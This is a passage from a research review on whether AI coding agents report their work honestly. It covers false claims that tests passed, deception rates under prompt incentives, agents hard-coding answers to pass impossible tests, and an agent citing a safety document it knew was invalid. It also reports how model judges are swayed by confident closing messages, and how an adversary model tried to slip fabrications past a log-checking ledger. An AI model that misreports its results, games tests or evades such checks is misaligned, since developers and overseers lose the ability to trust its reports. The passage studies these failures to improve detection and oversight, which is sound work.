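A controlled experiment also suggests that agents seldom make up test runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of rules in a repository changes how coding agents behave. He gave four agents three-step programming tasks in up to 20 small repositories, with hidden tests written beforehand for every task. In 440 of the 504 steps, the agents claimed that their tests passed. He could extract tool calls from the logs of two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both had run the test suite before their final message in every step, 180 for Claude Code and 108 for Codex CLI.

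These conditions favored testing. The tasks asked for new tests, and the main file in each repository had at most 123 lines, so running the suite took almost no time or compute. The count also doesn't show whether the last test run came after the last edit, so its result could be out of date. Dhuri could not make the same check for Gemini CLI or OpenCode.

He did confirm 13 "over-claims", but by this he means messages that claim completion when fewer than half of the hidden tests pass. Eleven of the 13 came from Codex CLI working under the rules file. One rule required an *idempotency key* for any operation that a caller might retry. The key is a label sent with each request so that a repeated payment, for example, goes through only once. Codex CLI applied the rule to operations where the task hadn't asked for a key. Its own tests sent the key and passed, but most of the hidden tests failed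 because they didn't send it.

In one of these messages, the agent reported that all 17 tests passed, while the code passed one of three hidden tests. The agent also stated openly that the new operation required the key. Dhuri considers the agent's reading of the rule defensible, and there was no deception under Xu and colleagues' hidden-test rule. The eleven failures come from four repositories, where later steps inherited a problem from the first, so they are not independent.

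The other two over-claims came from tasks in which a file in the repository recommended a package that does not exist. OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but none of the three hidden tests did. Codex CLI said it had implemented both required functions but added that its tests were failing because the package was missing, so it did disclose part of the problem.

An agent can run its tests every time and still mislead the developer about what the results show. The complaints in SWE-chat are consistent with this. They cover 235 claims that overstated success and only 21 that misreported a check result.

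In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and harness through six small coding scenarios, three times each, and compared every closing message with the command log. One category he counted includes runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any. Of 18 runs each, Gemini CLI had 5 in this category and Claude Code had 2. Most combinations had none.

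The same count also includes runs in which the agent ran a destructive command and didn't mention it, and runs in which it edited files and then said almost nothing. Parikh gives no separate figure for false test claims, so they could make up all of the seven runs or none. With 18 runs per combination, the difference between two and zero may also be chance.

### Why agents over-claim

The most common explanation for false claims of testing is that training rewards the appearance of success. Yang and colleagues credit this explanation to Tang and colleagues, who suggest that current rewards favor correct code and responses that sound finished, but give little weight to accurate reporting because it is harder to measure. If training rewards confident closing messages, agents will learn to write more of them.

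There is indirect support for this. Yang's team describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which researchers trained a model to predict the output of an agent's tools. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. But that model was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work, and persuasion doesn't work on every judge. In other tests the team cite, a persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Yang and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis on coding agents by training some with feedback on individual claims and comparing them with others on the same tasks. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it instead.

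There is much firmer evidence for the effect of incentives in the prompt than for the effect of incentives in training. Xu and colleagues ran every task in two versions, one with routine instructions and one with a short added passage that introduced a threat, a reward, an opportunity to go unchecked or a conflicting goal. In the coding tasks, all nine models deceived more often with the added passage. Their deception rates ranged from 1.6% to 22.2% with neutral prompts and from 10.7% to 68.1% with the added passage, and the average rose from about 10% to 37%. The judge could find deception only where an agent had received the relevant evidence, so these rates exclude cases where the agent lacked the facts.

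Some of the added passages come close to requesting the false report. In one non-coding task, a download fails, and the passage says that users can't review the files and that the agent should just return the download location. Few developers write prompts like that, although many mention deadlines. Heavier pressure doesn't always produce more deception. In tasks of this type, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of runs under a single incentive but in 19.3% under all four kinds of inducement combined, because it refused far more often.

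Lost context is a plausible cause of false claims, but there is little direct evidence for it. After compaction, a builder may guess a missing test result from what usually happens. The twelve SWE-chat claims that credited results to the wrong version are consistent with this. But agents can mix up versions even when they have the evidence. In the "deployed and healthy" case, the health check the agent relied on named the older commit.

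The long tasks in the same benchmark give mixed evidence about whether forgetting explains deception. These tasks extend over several turns, and the facts change along the way. With neutral prompts, six of the nine models deceived more often in the long tasks than in the coding ones; for Claude Opus 5, the rates were 58% and 20%. Forgetting would explain that difference, but it does not fit the one long case that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, which used an added incentive. In that case, the agent recorded in its notes that a safety document was no longer valid, then later cited the document anyway to get an aircraft case released. None of these studies varied how much of the session an agent kept in its prompt, which a proper test would require.

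Misread output is easier to document because it can be compared with the claim. The 21 misreported check results include the agent that filtered Biome's output down to a single line and read it as a clean result, but they are only about 6% of the 339 claims. More often, the agent had no output and inferred the effect of a change from having made it. In one session, the user's program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". But the routine discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment. The agent reread the routine and found the fault only after the user had restarted the server and run into the same errors.

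## What a reviewer can detect from the written record alone

A reviewer who receives the sentence "120 tests run, all pass, 90% branch coverage" and cannot run anything can either judge whether the report sounds right on its own or open the trajectory and compare the sentence with the commands and outputs behind it. Checking the trajectory takes much longer, but it can turn up evidence against a report that sounds right.

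Neither kind of reading seems to be enough. A reader can detect a false claim only where the record contradicts it or has a visible gap, and a false record may have neither. Finding nothing wrong therefore does not establish that the claim is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises need testing. The first premise does not account for the possibility that false reports differ in style from true ones, which could make a reader suspicious of a report with no visible error. The second premise covers only what can happen, but a developer also needs to know how often it happens. If false records with no visible errors were very rare and readers caught nearly all the other false records, a reader finding nothing wrong with a record would be good evidence that it was true, though not proof.

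### Reading the report alone

An admission of failure is the easiest thing to look for in a report. One developer tested how often a browser agent admits failure. The agent attempted each of four small web tasks, such as logging in to a site, 20 times with each of two models. A program then checked the page against a success condition that the agent never saw. The agent failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs, and it did not report a failure in any of them.

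The exception came from a separate test where the developer ended the agent's login session halfway through the task. One of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, after noticing that the login page had returned. The experiment is very small, nobody has repeated it, and other tasks would have produced other counts. Still, a reviewer who relied on the agent to admit failure would have accepted all 91 failures.

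Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for wording that might reveal false reports in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the state that the task required. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani classes 616 of these failures as *false success*, because the agent closed by claiming to have completed something, such as a refund. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or offered to hand over to a person. The closing messages in the remaining failures were ambiguous.

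False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Such a check may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that one domain with 15 cases isn't enough to establish this.

Advani then trained small classifiers on the closing messages. The simplest counts words and word pairs, and learns from labelled examples which of them accompany false success. On tasks absent from its training examples, it achieved an AUROC of 0.85, slightly better than a neural network with 184 million parameters. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

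The first premise is therefore too strong. A program that only counts words in one message produced a ranking far better than chance, even though it cannot find contradictions between that message and anything else.

Some of that success comes from the labels. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been", while genuine successes needed no such phrase. The phrases do not explain all of it, because removing the thirty most useful terms hardly changed one classifier's score. But when Advani trained the classifiers on the airline conversations and tested them on the shop conversations, or the reverse, they averaged only 0.66 to 0.70, so much of what they had learned was the vocabulary of one business. The sentence about 120 tests would help such a classifier little, since an honest builder would use the same words.

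### Judges that read the whole trajectory

Advani also gave complete tau2-bench trajectories to five language models and asked each whether the agent had completed the task. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The prompt had five versions. One simply showed the trajectory, one left out the agent's closing message, and one removed all of the agent's prose. Another asked the judge to work through a checklist, and the last asked it to go turn by turn.

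The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640, and some combinations did worse than chance. Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions, which gave them the means to find the discrepancies. They still missed most of them, and the highest score with the specification was 0.632.

According to Advani, the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Four of the five did better when they couldn't see that message, which is consistent with this explanation. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 trajectories. So a confident ending can mislead a judge that can see the whole trajectory, although in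 most of these cases it did not.

Two other results from the study are weaker than they look. Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. The judges scored at most 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.95. But every run in this comparison had failed, so the scores measure how well a method separates failures that the agent reported as successes from failures that it admitted. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. A reviewer could separate the two groups without a classifier by reading the agent's own database entry.

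The study also reports that, when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The reported precision (the share of flags that were right) is 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier ranked but about 45% of those the judge ranked. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge flagging a tenth of the runs could have found only 22% of the false successes.

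AUROC does not depend on that share, so it allows a fairer comparison. On tau2-bench, the best judge scored 0.64 and the classifiers scored about 0.83. But the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges had seen none. All five judge models also date from before 2026, and the tasks involved customer service rather than software.

### Checking a report claim by claim

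A newer model did much better on real coding sessions. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a complete work report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing the user said or did afterwards. They instructed it to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the trajectory, and look for the kinds of error they had found in users' complaints. It returns a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons.

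In the baseline, the same model received the same material and a single request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. It could search the trajectory freely. The researchers scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | Unfaithful claims detected | Flags that were right | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 2.24% |
| Baseline | 59.71% | 78.75% | 4.17% |

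The same model, given the same files, missed 40% of the unfaithful claims under one set of instructions and 13% under another. The comparison doesn't show which part of the instructions helped. It could have been the list of known errors or the demand for a verdict on every claim.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The saved code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, but the baseline found nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector wrongly flagged another report, which said that an installation command had created a certain file. The file was absent before the command ran, and the command succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody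 had checked for the file afterwards.

The correct answers used to calculate the 87% came from human annotators who had read the same trajectories. They left a claim unresolved when they could not settle it from the trajectory, and the researchers excluded those claims from the scoring. FaithDetector thus found 87% of the false or unsupported claims that a person could identify from the record. If a claim was false but the record looked consistent, the annotators would have marked it as faithful or left it unresolved. The experiment can't test the second premise because it can't count false claims that leave no trace.

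### Records with a known falsehood

Counting those requires knowing the truth independently of the record. Dai and colleagues knew it because they produced the records themselves and then falsified some of them. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 in five agent harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for a total of 140 runs. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bugs from open-source projects.

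Three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then read each record along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code. They were asked, among other things, what fault in the program the agent had been dealing with, and they named it correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, respectively. None exceeded 17% when given only the final code, so the records were evidently informative and the models understood them.

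Readers also judged whether a record had been altered. For 115 of the runs, the researchers made a copy with one change. They removed an entry, added one for something that never happened, or rewrote one, for example by turning a failing test result into a passing one. Each reader saw the original and the copy in separate sessions. Twenty volunteers judged the same records, with three volunteers assigned to each copy and the majority verdict used.

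| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Removed entries | Rewritten entries | Invented entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

The last three columns break down the detection rate by type of change. Gemini's rate is high partly because it also flags many unaltered records. For the smallest changes, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the originals. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a missing entry and 20% of the clean ones, so its verdict gave almost no indication of whether an entry was missing. Claude Sonnet 5's detection rate stayed between 44% and 53% regardless of the size of the change.

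These results are for careful alterations, and cruder ones would be easier to detect. At first, a model that saw both copies side by side could pick out the altered one 84% of the time, because the editing script left clues such as missing identifiers and token counts that no longer added up. The researchers repaired the script until the same model's success rate fell to 57.5%, which is not significantly better than chance, although a model from another company still picked out the altered copy 61% of the time. The alterations that rewrote test results left the error trace and exit code in place, so a more thorough forgery could have been even harder to detect.

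The researchers in this experiment altered the records after the runs, so applying the detection rates to builders that make false claims about their tests requires an inference. A builder that invents a result usually can't edit the trajectory, so a reader can compare the invented result with an intact record. The rates may be too pessimistic for that case. They may be too optimistic for a builder that writes 120 tests without assertions, because everything in the resulting long record agrees, while the researchers changed one entry in a record that was otherwise true.

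A smaller experiment by the same researchers comes closer. They modified the aider harness so that, in 14 runs, it ended its record with a paragraph saying that the agent had rerun the whole suite and that "every test passes". The model hadn't written that paragraph, but to a reader it looked like a builder's ordinary closing claim. The record contained no output from any test run.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked whether anyone had altered the record after the run, it flagged 9. When they asked directly whether the record was a faithful account, or left out, changed or added something, it flagged all 14 and identified the sentence each time. The more direct question also raised the number of honest records it flagged from 3 of 14 to 5 of 13. In answer to the direct question,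 DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 false records, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones.

In another 14 runs, the modified harness left out one of the model's replies. Even when asked the direct question, neither reader could distinguish these records from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 unfaithful, and DeepSeek called 8. This supports the second premise well, at least where the harness is at fault. A reader can notice that a claimed test run has no output, but a missing reply may leave no visible gap in the record.

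### How readers overrate their evidence

The same readers, who could not always detect a false record, also did badly at identifying which parts of a verdict rested on solid evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and state whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. The researchers then used a mechanical rule to trace each quotation to its source, counting the agent's prose as narration and tool output as corroboration.

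Claude Sonnet 5 claimed corroboration for 87% of its quotations, but 69% had it under the rule. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Between 4% and 15% of each model's quotations did not appear in the material.

Tool output and an agent's own claims can be hard to tell apart in a written record. In one record, a tool's output confirms that a test file is unchanged, and the agent's next message repeats this after opening with "All checks pass". The two passages seem to report the same thing, but a reader who quotes the message has cited the agent's claim instead of the tool's output. Five people who classified 100 of the quotations agreed with the rule on 82, and when they disagreed about authorship, they were usually stricter than the rule.

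The rule is lenient in accepting tool output as corroboration, because the harness filed that output and could have altered it. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from documents that the harness had not written. The share is low mainly because of the study's design, which gave the readers only two such documents: the failing test's output and the final code changes.

The gap between claimed and actual corroboration is harder to dismiss. Before testing records from runs driven by GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overstate its corroboration by at least 10 percentage points, and it did so by 30. If a model reviewer writes that "the log confirms" the builder's 120 passes, asking how sure it is won't settle whether the quoted line comes from the test runner or from the builder's summary of the runner's output, so the developer should check the source.

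### What a clean verdict is worth

The developer wants to know how likely a record is to be false when a reader has found nothing wrong with it. That depends on the reader's detection and false alarm rates, and also on the share of records that are false to begin with. Suppose that 10% are false and that the reader performs like Claude Sonnet 5 on the altered records, with a 49% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

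Of 1,000 records, 100 are then false. The reader flags 49 of them and misses 51. Of the 900 sound records, it wrongly flags 45 and clears 855. It clears 906 records in all, and the share of false ones among them is

51 ÷ (51 + 855) ≈ 5.6%.

The clean verdict lowers the chance of a false record from 10% to 5.6%. Here is the same calculation for all four readers, using rates from the altered records.

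| Reader | Records flagged per 1,000 | False records among those flagged | False records among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 52% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 463 | 18% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 229 | 21% | 6.6% |
| Human panel | 127 | 29% | 7.2% |

Gemini's clean verdicts are the most reassuring, but a developer using it would have to investigate nearly half of all records and would find nothing wrong in four out of five of them. A flag from Claude Sonnet 5 is much stronger evidence. It raises the chance that a record is false from 10% to about 52%, which is ample reason to rerun the tests.

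Reducing false alarms would barely make a clean verdict more reliable. Even if Claude Sonnet 5 never flagged a sound record, a record it cleared would still have a 5.4% chance of being false, because the model would still miss the same 51 false records. To lower that chance to 1% at its actual false alarm rate, it would have to detect more than 91% of the false records. The chance also depends on how many records are false to begin with. If a third were false, a record the model cleared would have about a 21% chance of being false.

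FaithDetector's rates give a much better result. If 10% of claims are again assumed to be unfaithful, a claim that it clears has only about a 1.5% chance of being unfaithful. But this holds only for claims that can be checked against the trajectory. If the trajectory contained no evidence against a fifth of the false claims, and FaithDetector cleared all of those, its detection rate would fall to about 70%. The chance that a cleared claim was unfaithful would more than double, to 3.3%. Nobody has measured the real share of false testing claims that the trajectory contains no evidence against, so a developer cannot say how reliable a clean verdict on a real report is.

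### Why some readers succeed and others fail

FaithDetector found most of the false claims it was given, while Advani's judges did little better than chance. The studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of falsehood, so no single cause can account for the gap. One large difference is that Yang and colleagues scored only claims that a human had been able to judge from the trajectory, so the trajectory contained evidence against every unfaithful claim they scored.

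A complete trajectory would also expose the three false versions of the builder's report. It would show that no test ran, that an edit followed the last run, or that the tests assert nothing. The second premise is therefore weaker here than it first seems, because a false claim about testing will often leave evidence in a complete trajectory even if the report reads perfectly. But the reader has to look for that evidence, and someone who asks whether the session went well may never compare the time of the last edit with that of the last test.

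Other false claims leave much less evidence in the record. A test that expects the wrong delivery charge can still pass and produce an authentic log. To notice the error, the reader would have to know the correct charge, which means going back to the developer's request and perhaps beyond it. Weak tests are similarly hard to detect. A reader could work out that a test at 60 pounds does not check the exact threshold of 50, but doing this for 120 tests would amount to mutation testing by hand. If the builder never measured coverage, nobody can work out the true figure for a large program by reading its code.

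Failures are much easier to detect when the agent discloses them. When Advani compared the judges' verdicts on honest and false failures, every judge rated the honest ones as more likely to have failed, under all five prompts. This is unsurprising, since the agent admits an honest failure. But a judge can therefore look competent on a set of mostly admitted failures and still do badly on the false ones, which matter more. A reader with the full trajectory may still find an admission that the report leaves out, as in the Tornado repair, where the agent had written that its implementation was incomplete before it reported success.

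Such admissions are not dependable. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had the highest false success rate of the eight model families on tau2-bench, at 79% of its failures. Advani read its reasoning and found that the model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Reading that reasoning would therefore have given a reviewer more assurance that the task had succeeded.

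Finally, a contradiction found in the log is only as reliable as the log itself. A builder that runs a command to print "120 passed" creates a genuine tool output, and a reader who sees the output without the command could mistake it for a result from the test runner. If the harness drops entries, as SWE-agent sometimes does, a missing test command may mean that the builder invented its results or only that the record is incomplete. To find out which, the reviewer would need a list of the processes that ran, kept by something other than the builder and its harness, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside theirs.

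## Execution records the builder cannot write

A trajectory may contain a test command followed by output showing 120 passes, but both lines come from a file that the harness wrote. An *execution record* is an account of which processes ran, and with what result, written by something outside the builder and its harness. A line such as "pytest, exit code 0" belongs to the written record if the harness saves it, but to an execution record if it is saved by a monitoring program that the harness cannot control.

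Dai and colleagues use the legal term *hearsay* for a record that only its own writer vouches for. They call a record *evidentiary* if someone who was absent from the run can check it without trusting the writer.

### What a seal protects

The easiest protection to add to a harness is a *seal*, Dai and colleagues' word for a checksum, hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own log. All of these rely on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short value called a *hash*. With a good hash function, even a tiny change to the text changes the hash, and nobody can in practice find another text with the same hash.

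In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also depends on the entry before it. The logging system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes each hash from the previous hash, a sequence number and the new entry's content. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that is far too long to work through by hand. A toy rule with the same structure multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a harness logs the number of failing tests after each of three runs, starting the chain from 11.

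| Entry | Failing tests | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 × 7 + 4 = 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 2 | 81 × 7 + 2 = 569 | 69 |
| 3 | 0 | 69 × 7 + 0 = 483 | 83 |

If someone changes the 4 in the first entry to 0, a checker who recomputes the chain gets 77 for that entry instead of the stored 81. Replacing the 81 with 77 leaves the next two hashes wrong, because they should then be 41 and 87. Anyone who controls the whole file can recompute all of them, so *aiAuthZ* warns that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the last hash with a copy held elsewhere. If an outside party recorded the original last hash, 83, when the log was closed, it won't match the 87 at the end of the rewritten chain.

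A *digital signature* adds the signer's identity. The signer combines the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces its methods to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and similar logs already protect web certificates.

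These methods protect *integrity*, meaning that the entries have not changed since someone wrote them. They do not show whether the entries were true when written. If 5 tests had failed in the first run and the harness had logged 4, the chain in the table would still verify.

Dai and colleagues tested this on the modified aider harness, which left out a model reply in 14 runs and added an invented claim of passing tests in another 14. They had the harness hash-chain its own record. All 28 false records still passed verification, because the chain protected whatever the harness wrote.

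Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no better seal could fix this. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own log and may leave events out, but never invents any. For example, a builder might claim that the test suite passed every time it ran. The suite may have run once and passed, or it may have failed and then passed on a second run, with the failure left out of the log. Both histories leave the same log, with the same hashes and signatures, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable".

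One authenticated failure is enough to refute the claim, but supporting the claim requires a record in which any failure would have appeared. It is generous to assume that the builder never invents events. Without that assumption, a log written only by the builder's side is even less informative.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues log activity at those two points. All traffic with the model passes through a *proxy*, a relay program that logs every request and reply. In the environment, a monitor logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both write to a *ledger*, a table that accepts new rows but no edits. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one. The chain is stronger evidence here than in the aider experiment because the party under examination does not write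 the entries. Another small program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit.

A script compares the record with the ledger, without relying on a reader's judgement. It splits the record into units, each of which is a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. If the ledger contains a unit that the record lacks, the harness omitted it. The researchers call the search for these omissions the *query*. They also run a *reverse check* for units in the record that have no counterpart in the ledger, which means the harness invented or rewrote them.

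In the aider runs with the invented paragraph, the record ended with a sentence claiming that every test passes. The ledger had nothing after the model's actual reply, so the reverse check flagged that sentence. Together, the two checks found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had verified.

In later, harder tests, the checks were run on one unfamiliar record at a time, as they would be in an audit. The alterations were of the same careful kind that readers had struggled with, and included invented, rewritten and omitted material.

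| Runs | Alterations reported | Inventions | Rewrites | Omissions | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 37 or 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses driven by GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses driven by GPT-5.5, added later | 52 of 56 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 56 |

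The top row gives two figures because the reverse check was applied with two versions of its exemption list. The list covers text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, such as an error message for the model. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the check flagged 37 clean records. They extended the list after reading the records, and the number dropped to 1. The lower figure is therefore partly fitted to those records.

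The GPT-5.5 runs remove that doubt, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. No false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. It doesn't mean that the rules were too lax to flag anything, though. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the check flagged every one. (The count of omissions in the bottom row depends on a correction to the scoring script, which could not read one harness's database format properly. As originally registered, the script found 16 of the 21.)

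The zero also applies only to the reverse check. The query correctly reported missing material in 15 of the same 84 unaltered records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, whose saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had sent. The check was designed to detect forgery, but an ordinary bug caused these omissions. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

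Claude Sonnet 5 detected about half of the alterations when it read similar records without the ledger. If we again assume that 10% of records are false, and that the checks perform as they did in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, a record that passes both checks has about a 0.3% chance of being false, compared with 5.6% for a record that Claude Sonnet 5 clears. "False" here means only that the record differs from what happened in the session, so the calculation doesn't measure whether the tests were any good.

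Giving the ledger to a model reader did not have the same effect. On the original runs, the rate at which readers named the program's fault changed by two percentage points or less. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 did six points worse with the ledger. The researchers didn't ask readers who had the ledger to look for alterations, so it is unknown whether a model could do the comparison itself.

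The researchers tested the check against an adversary, a model that received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger and tried to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without triggering the check. The check caught 65. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line fix. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but the fix also made it flag 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

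### What the ledger takes on trust

The ledger is reliable only if two assumptions hold. One is that the harness cannot reach the model by another route or write to the ledger itself. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded.

The other assumption is that the ledger's operator is honest. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the same operator runs both the log and the agents, outsiders may still have to trust that operator, even when the log can reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues could partly address this because the model's provider stores its own copy of each call. They retrieved the copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about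 three quarters of the calls, and all of those copies matched.

This safeguard is weaker if one company supplies both the harness and the model, as with Codex and Claude Code. The provider's copy still helps detect a faulty harness, but it does not come from an unrelated party.

The overhead looks modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call, and the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much. The evidence comes from fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, run by one research group. A session that lasts for hours and starts other agents would be a harder test.

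### A failing test reported as passing

A log of model traffic contains what the harness sent the model, which may differ from what happened. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with another modified harness, which reported a pass to both the model and the record whenever the task's test failed. The false result therefore also entered the model side of the ledger, so comparing the record with that side would have revealed no discrepancy.

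The environment side had the real exit code of the test process. The tests failed in 11 of the 14 runs, and the exit code exposed the false pass in all 11. It raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

The check applies two rules. The return code in the harness's record must equal the exit code that the monitor logged for that process. If the record shows a pass for a step that ran the test runner, the runner itself must have exited with 0. The second rule should also help when an agent innocently pipes pytest into `tail`, because a process log has a separate entry for pytest.

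In most of these runs, the false result did little damage. The model repaired the program in 12 of the 14, although it saw only passes. For the two unrepaired programs, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported from the record alone that the fault remained. When it was also given the ledger, it wrongly reported that both faults were fixed. Only the process side could confirm a pass, since the model side could confirm only that somebody had reported one. Two runs prove little, but they suggest a risk in giving a reader a large outside record without saying which part of it bears on the question.

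From a few rows of such a log, the developer of the online shop could tell whether the builder had reported 120 tests that never ran, or that ran before the last edit. One row would show that pytest started, with which arguments, and that it ended with exit code 0. The rows on file changes would show whether the builder edited the discount function afterwards.

### Truthgate and the impossible tasks

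Unlike the ledger in *Hearsay*, which guards against the harness, the record Ghosh (2026) built in *Truthgate* guards against the agent. Ghosh used it to study what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly.

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) that alters the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the shop, the specification might call for a 10% discount while a test passes only if 2,000 pence becomes 1,700 instead of 1,800. A *one-off* task changes a single expected value in this way, while a *conflicting* task keeps the correct assertion and adds the wrong one, so the tests also contradict each other. No program that follows the specification can pass, so researchers can count every pass as cheating without having to judge whether it was earned.

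The 2025 models in the original study cheated at very different rates depending on the setting. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses real repositories with many files, but only 2.9% of those built from LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function. Cheating was also harder to detect on the SWE-bench tasks, where model judges caught 42% to 65% of cheats, compared with 86% to 89% on the LiveCodeBench tasks.

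Truthgate uses only the LiveCodeBench tasks. Each run takes place in a *container*, an isolated environment on a host computer, without network access. The agent can do anything inside the container, including edit the visible tests. But every tool call goes through a signing program on the host, where the agent cannot reach it, and the program logs the call's arguments and result. The host's operating system also counts attempts to use the network. When the agent finishes, the host stops the container, copies out the files, and runs the visible tests on the copy in a fresh container. It also runs hidden checks, which are the original tests from before they were made impossible to pass. The verdicts are also signed, and anyone who has the evidence can recompute them. Ghosh recomputed all 1,275 verdicts of the main study and got the same results.

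Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Every cheat was a special case that returned the required answer for the one input the faulty test used. No model passed a conflicting task.

Ghosh compared detection methods on 55 cheats and 202 honest passes, including some from runs in which the prompt had announced a review.

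| Method | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Model judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the host's record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The comparison omits the hidden checks because they identify every cheat by construction. Ghosh had expected the host's record to reveal cheats that the judge would miss. In an early comparison, the judge caught all 11 cheats and the rules caught one.

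Judges had trouble in other studies, but the final report alone was enough for a perfect score here because the agents disclosed their cheating in it. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know". In all 55 cases, the agent disclosed the special case. One wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats during the session, though they mostly wrote no visible text.

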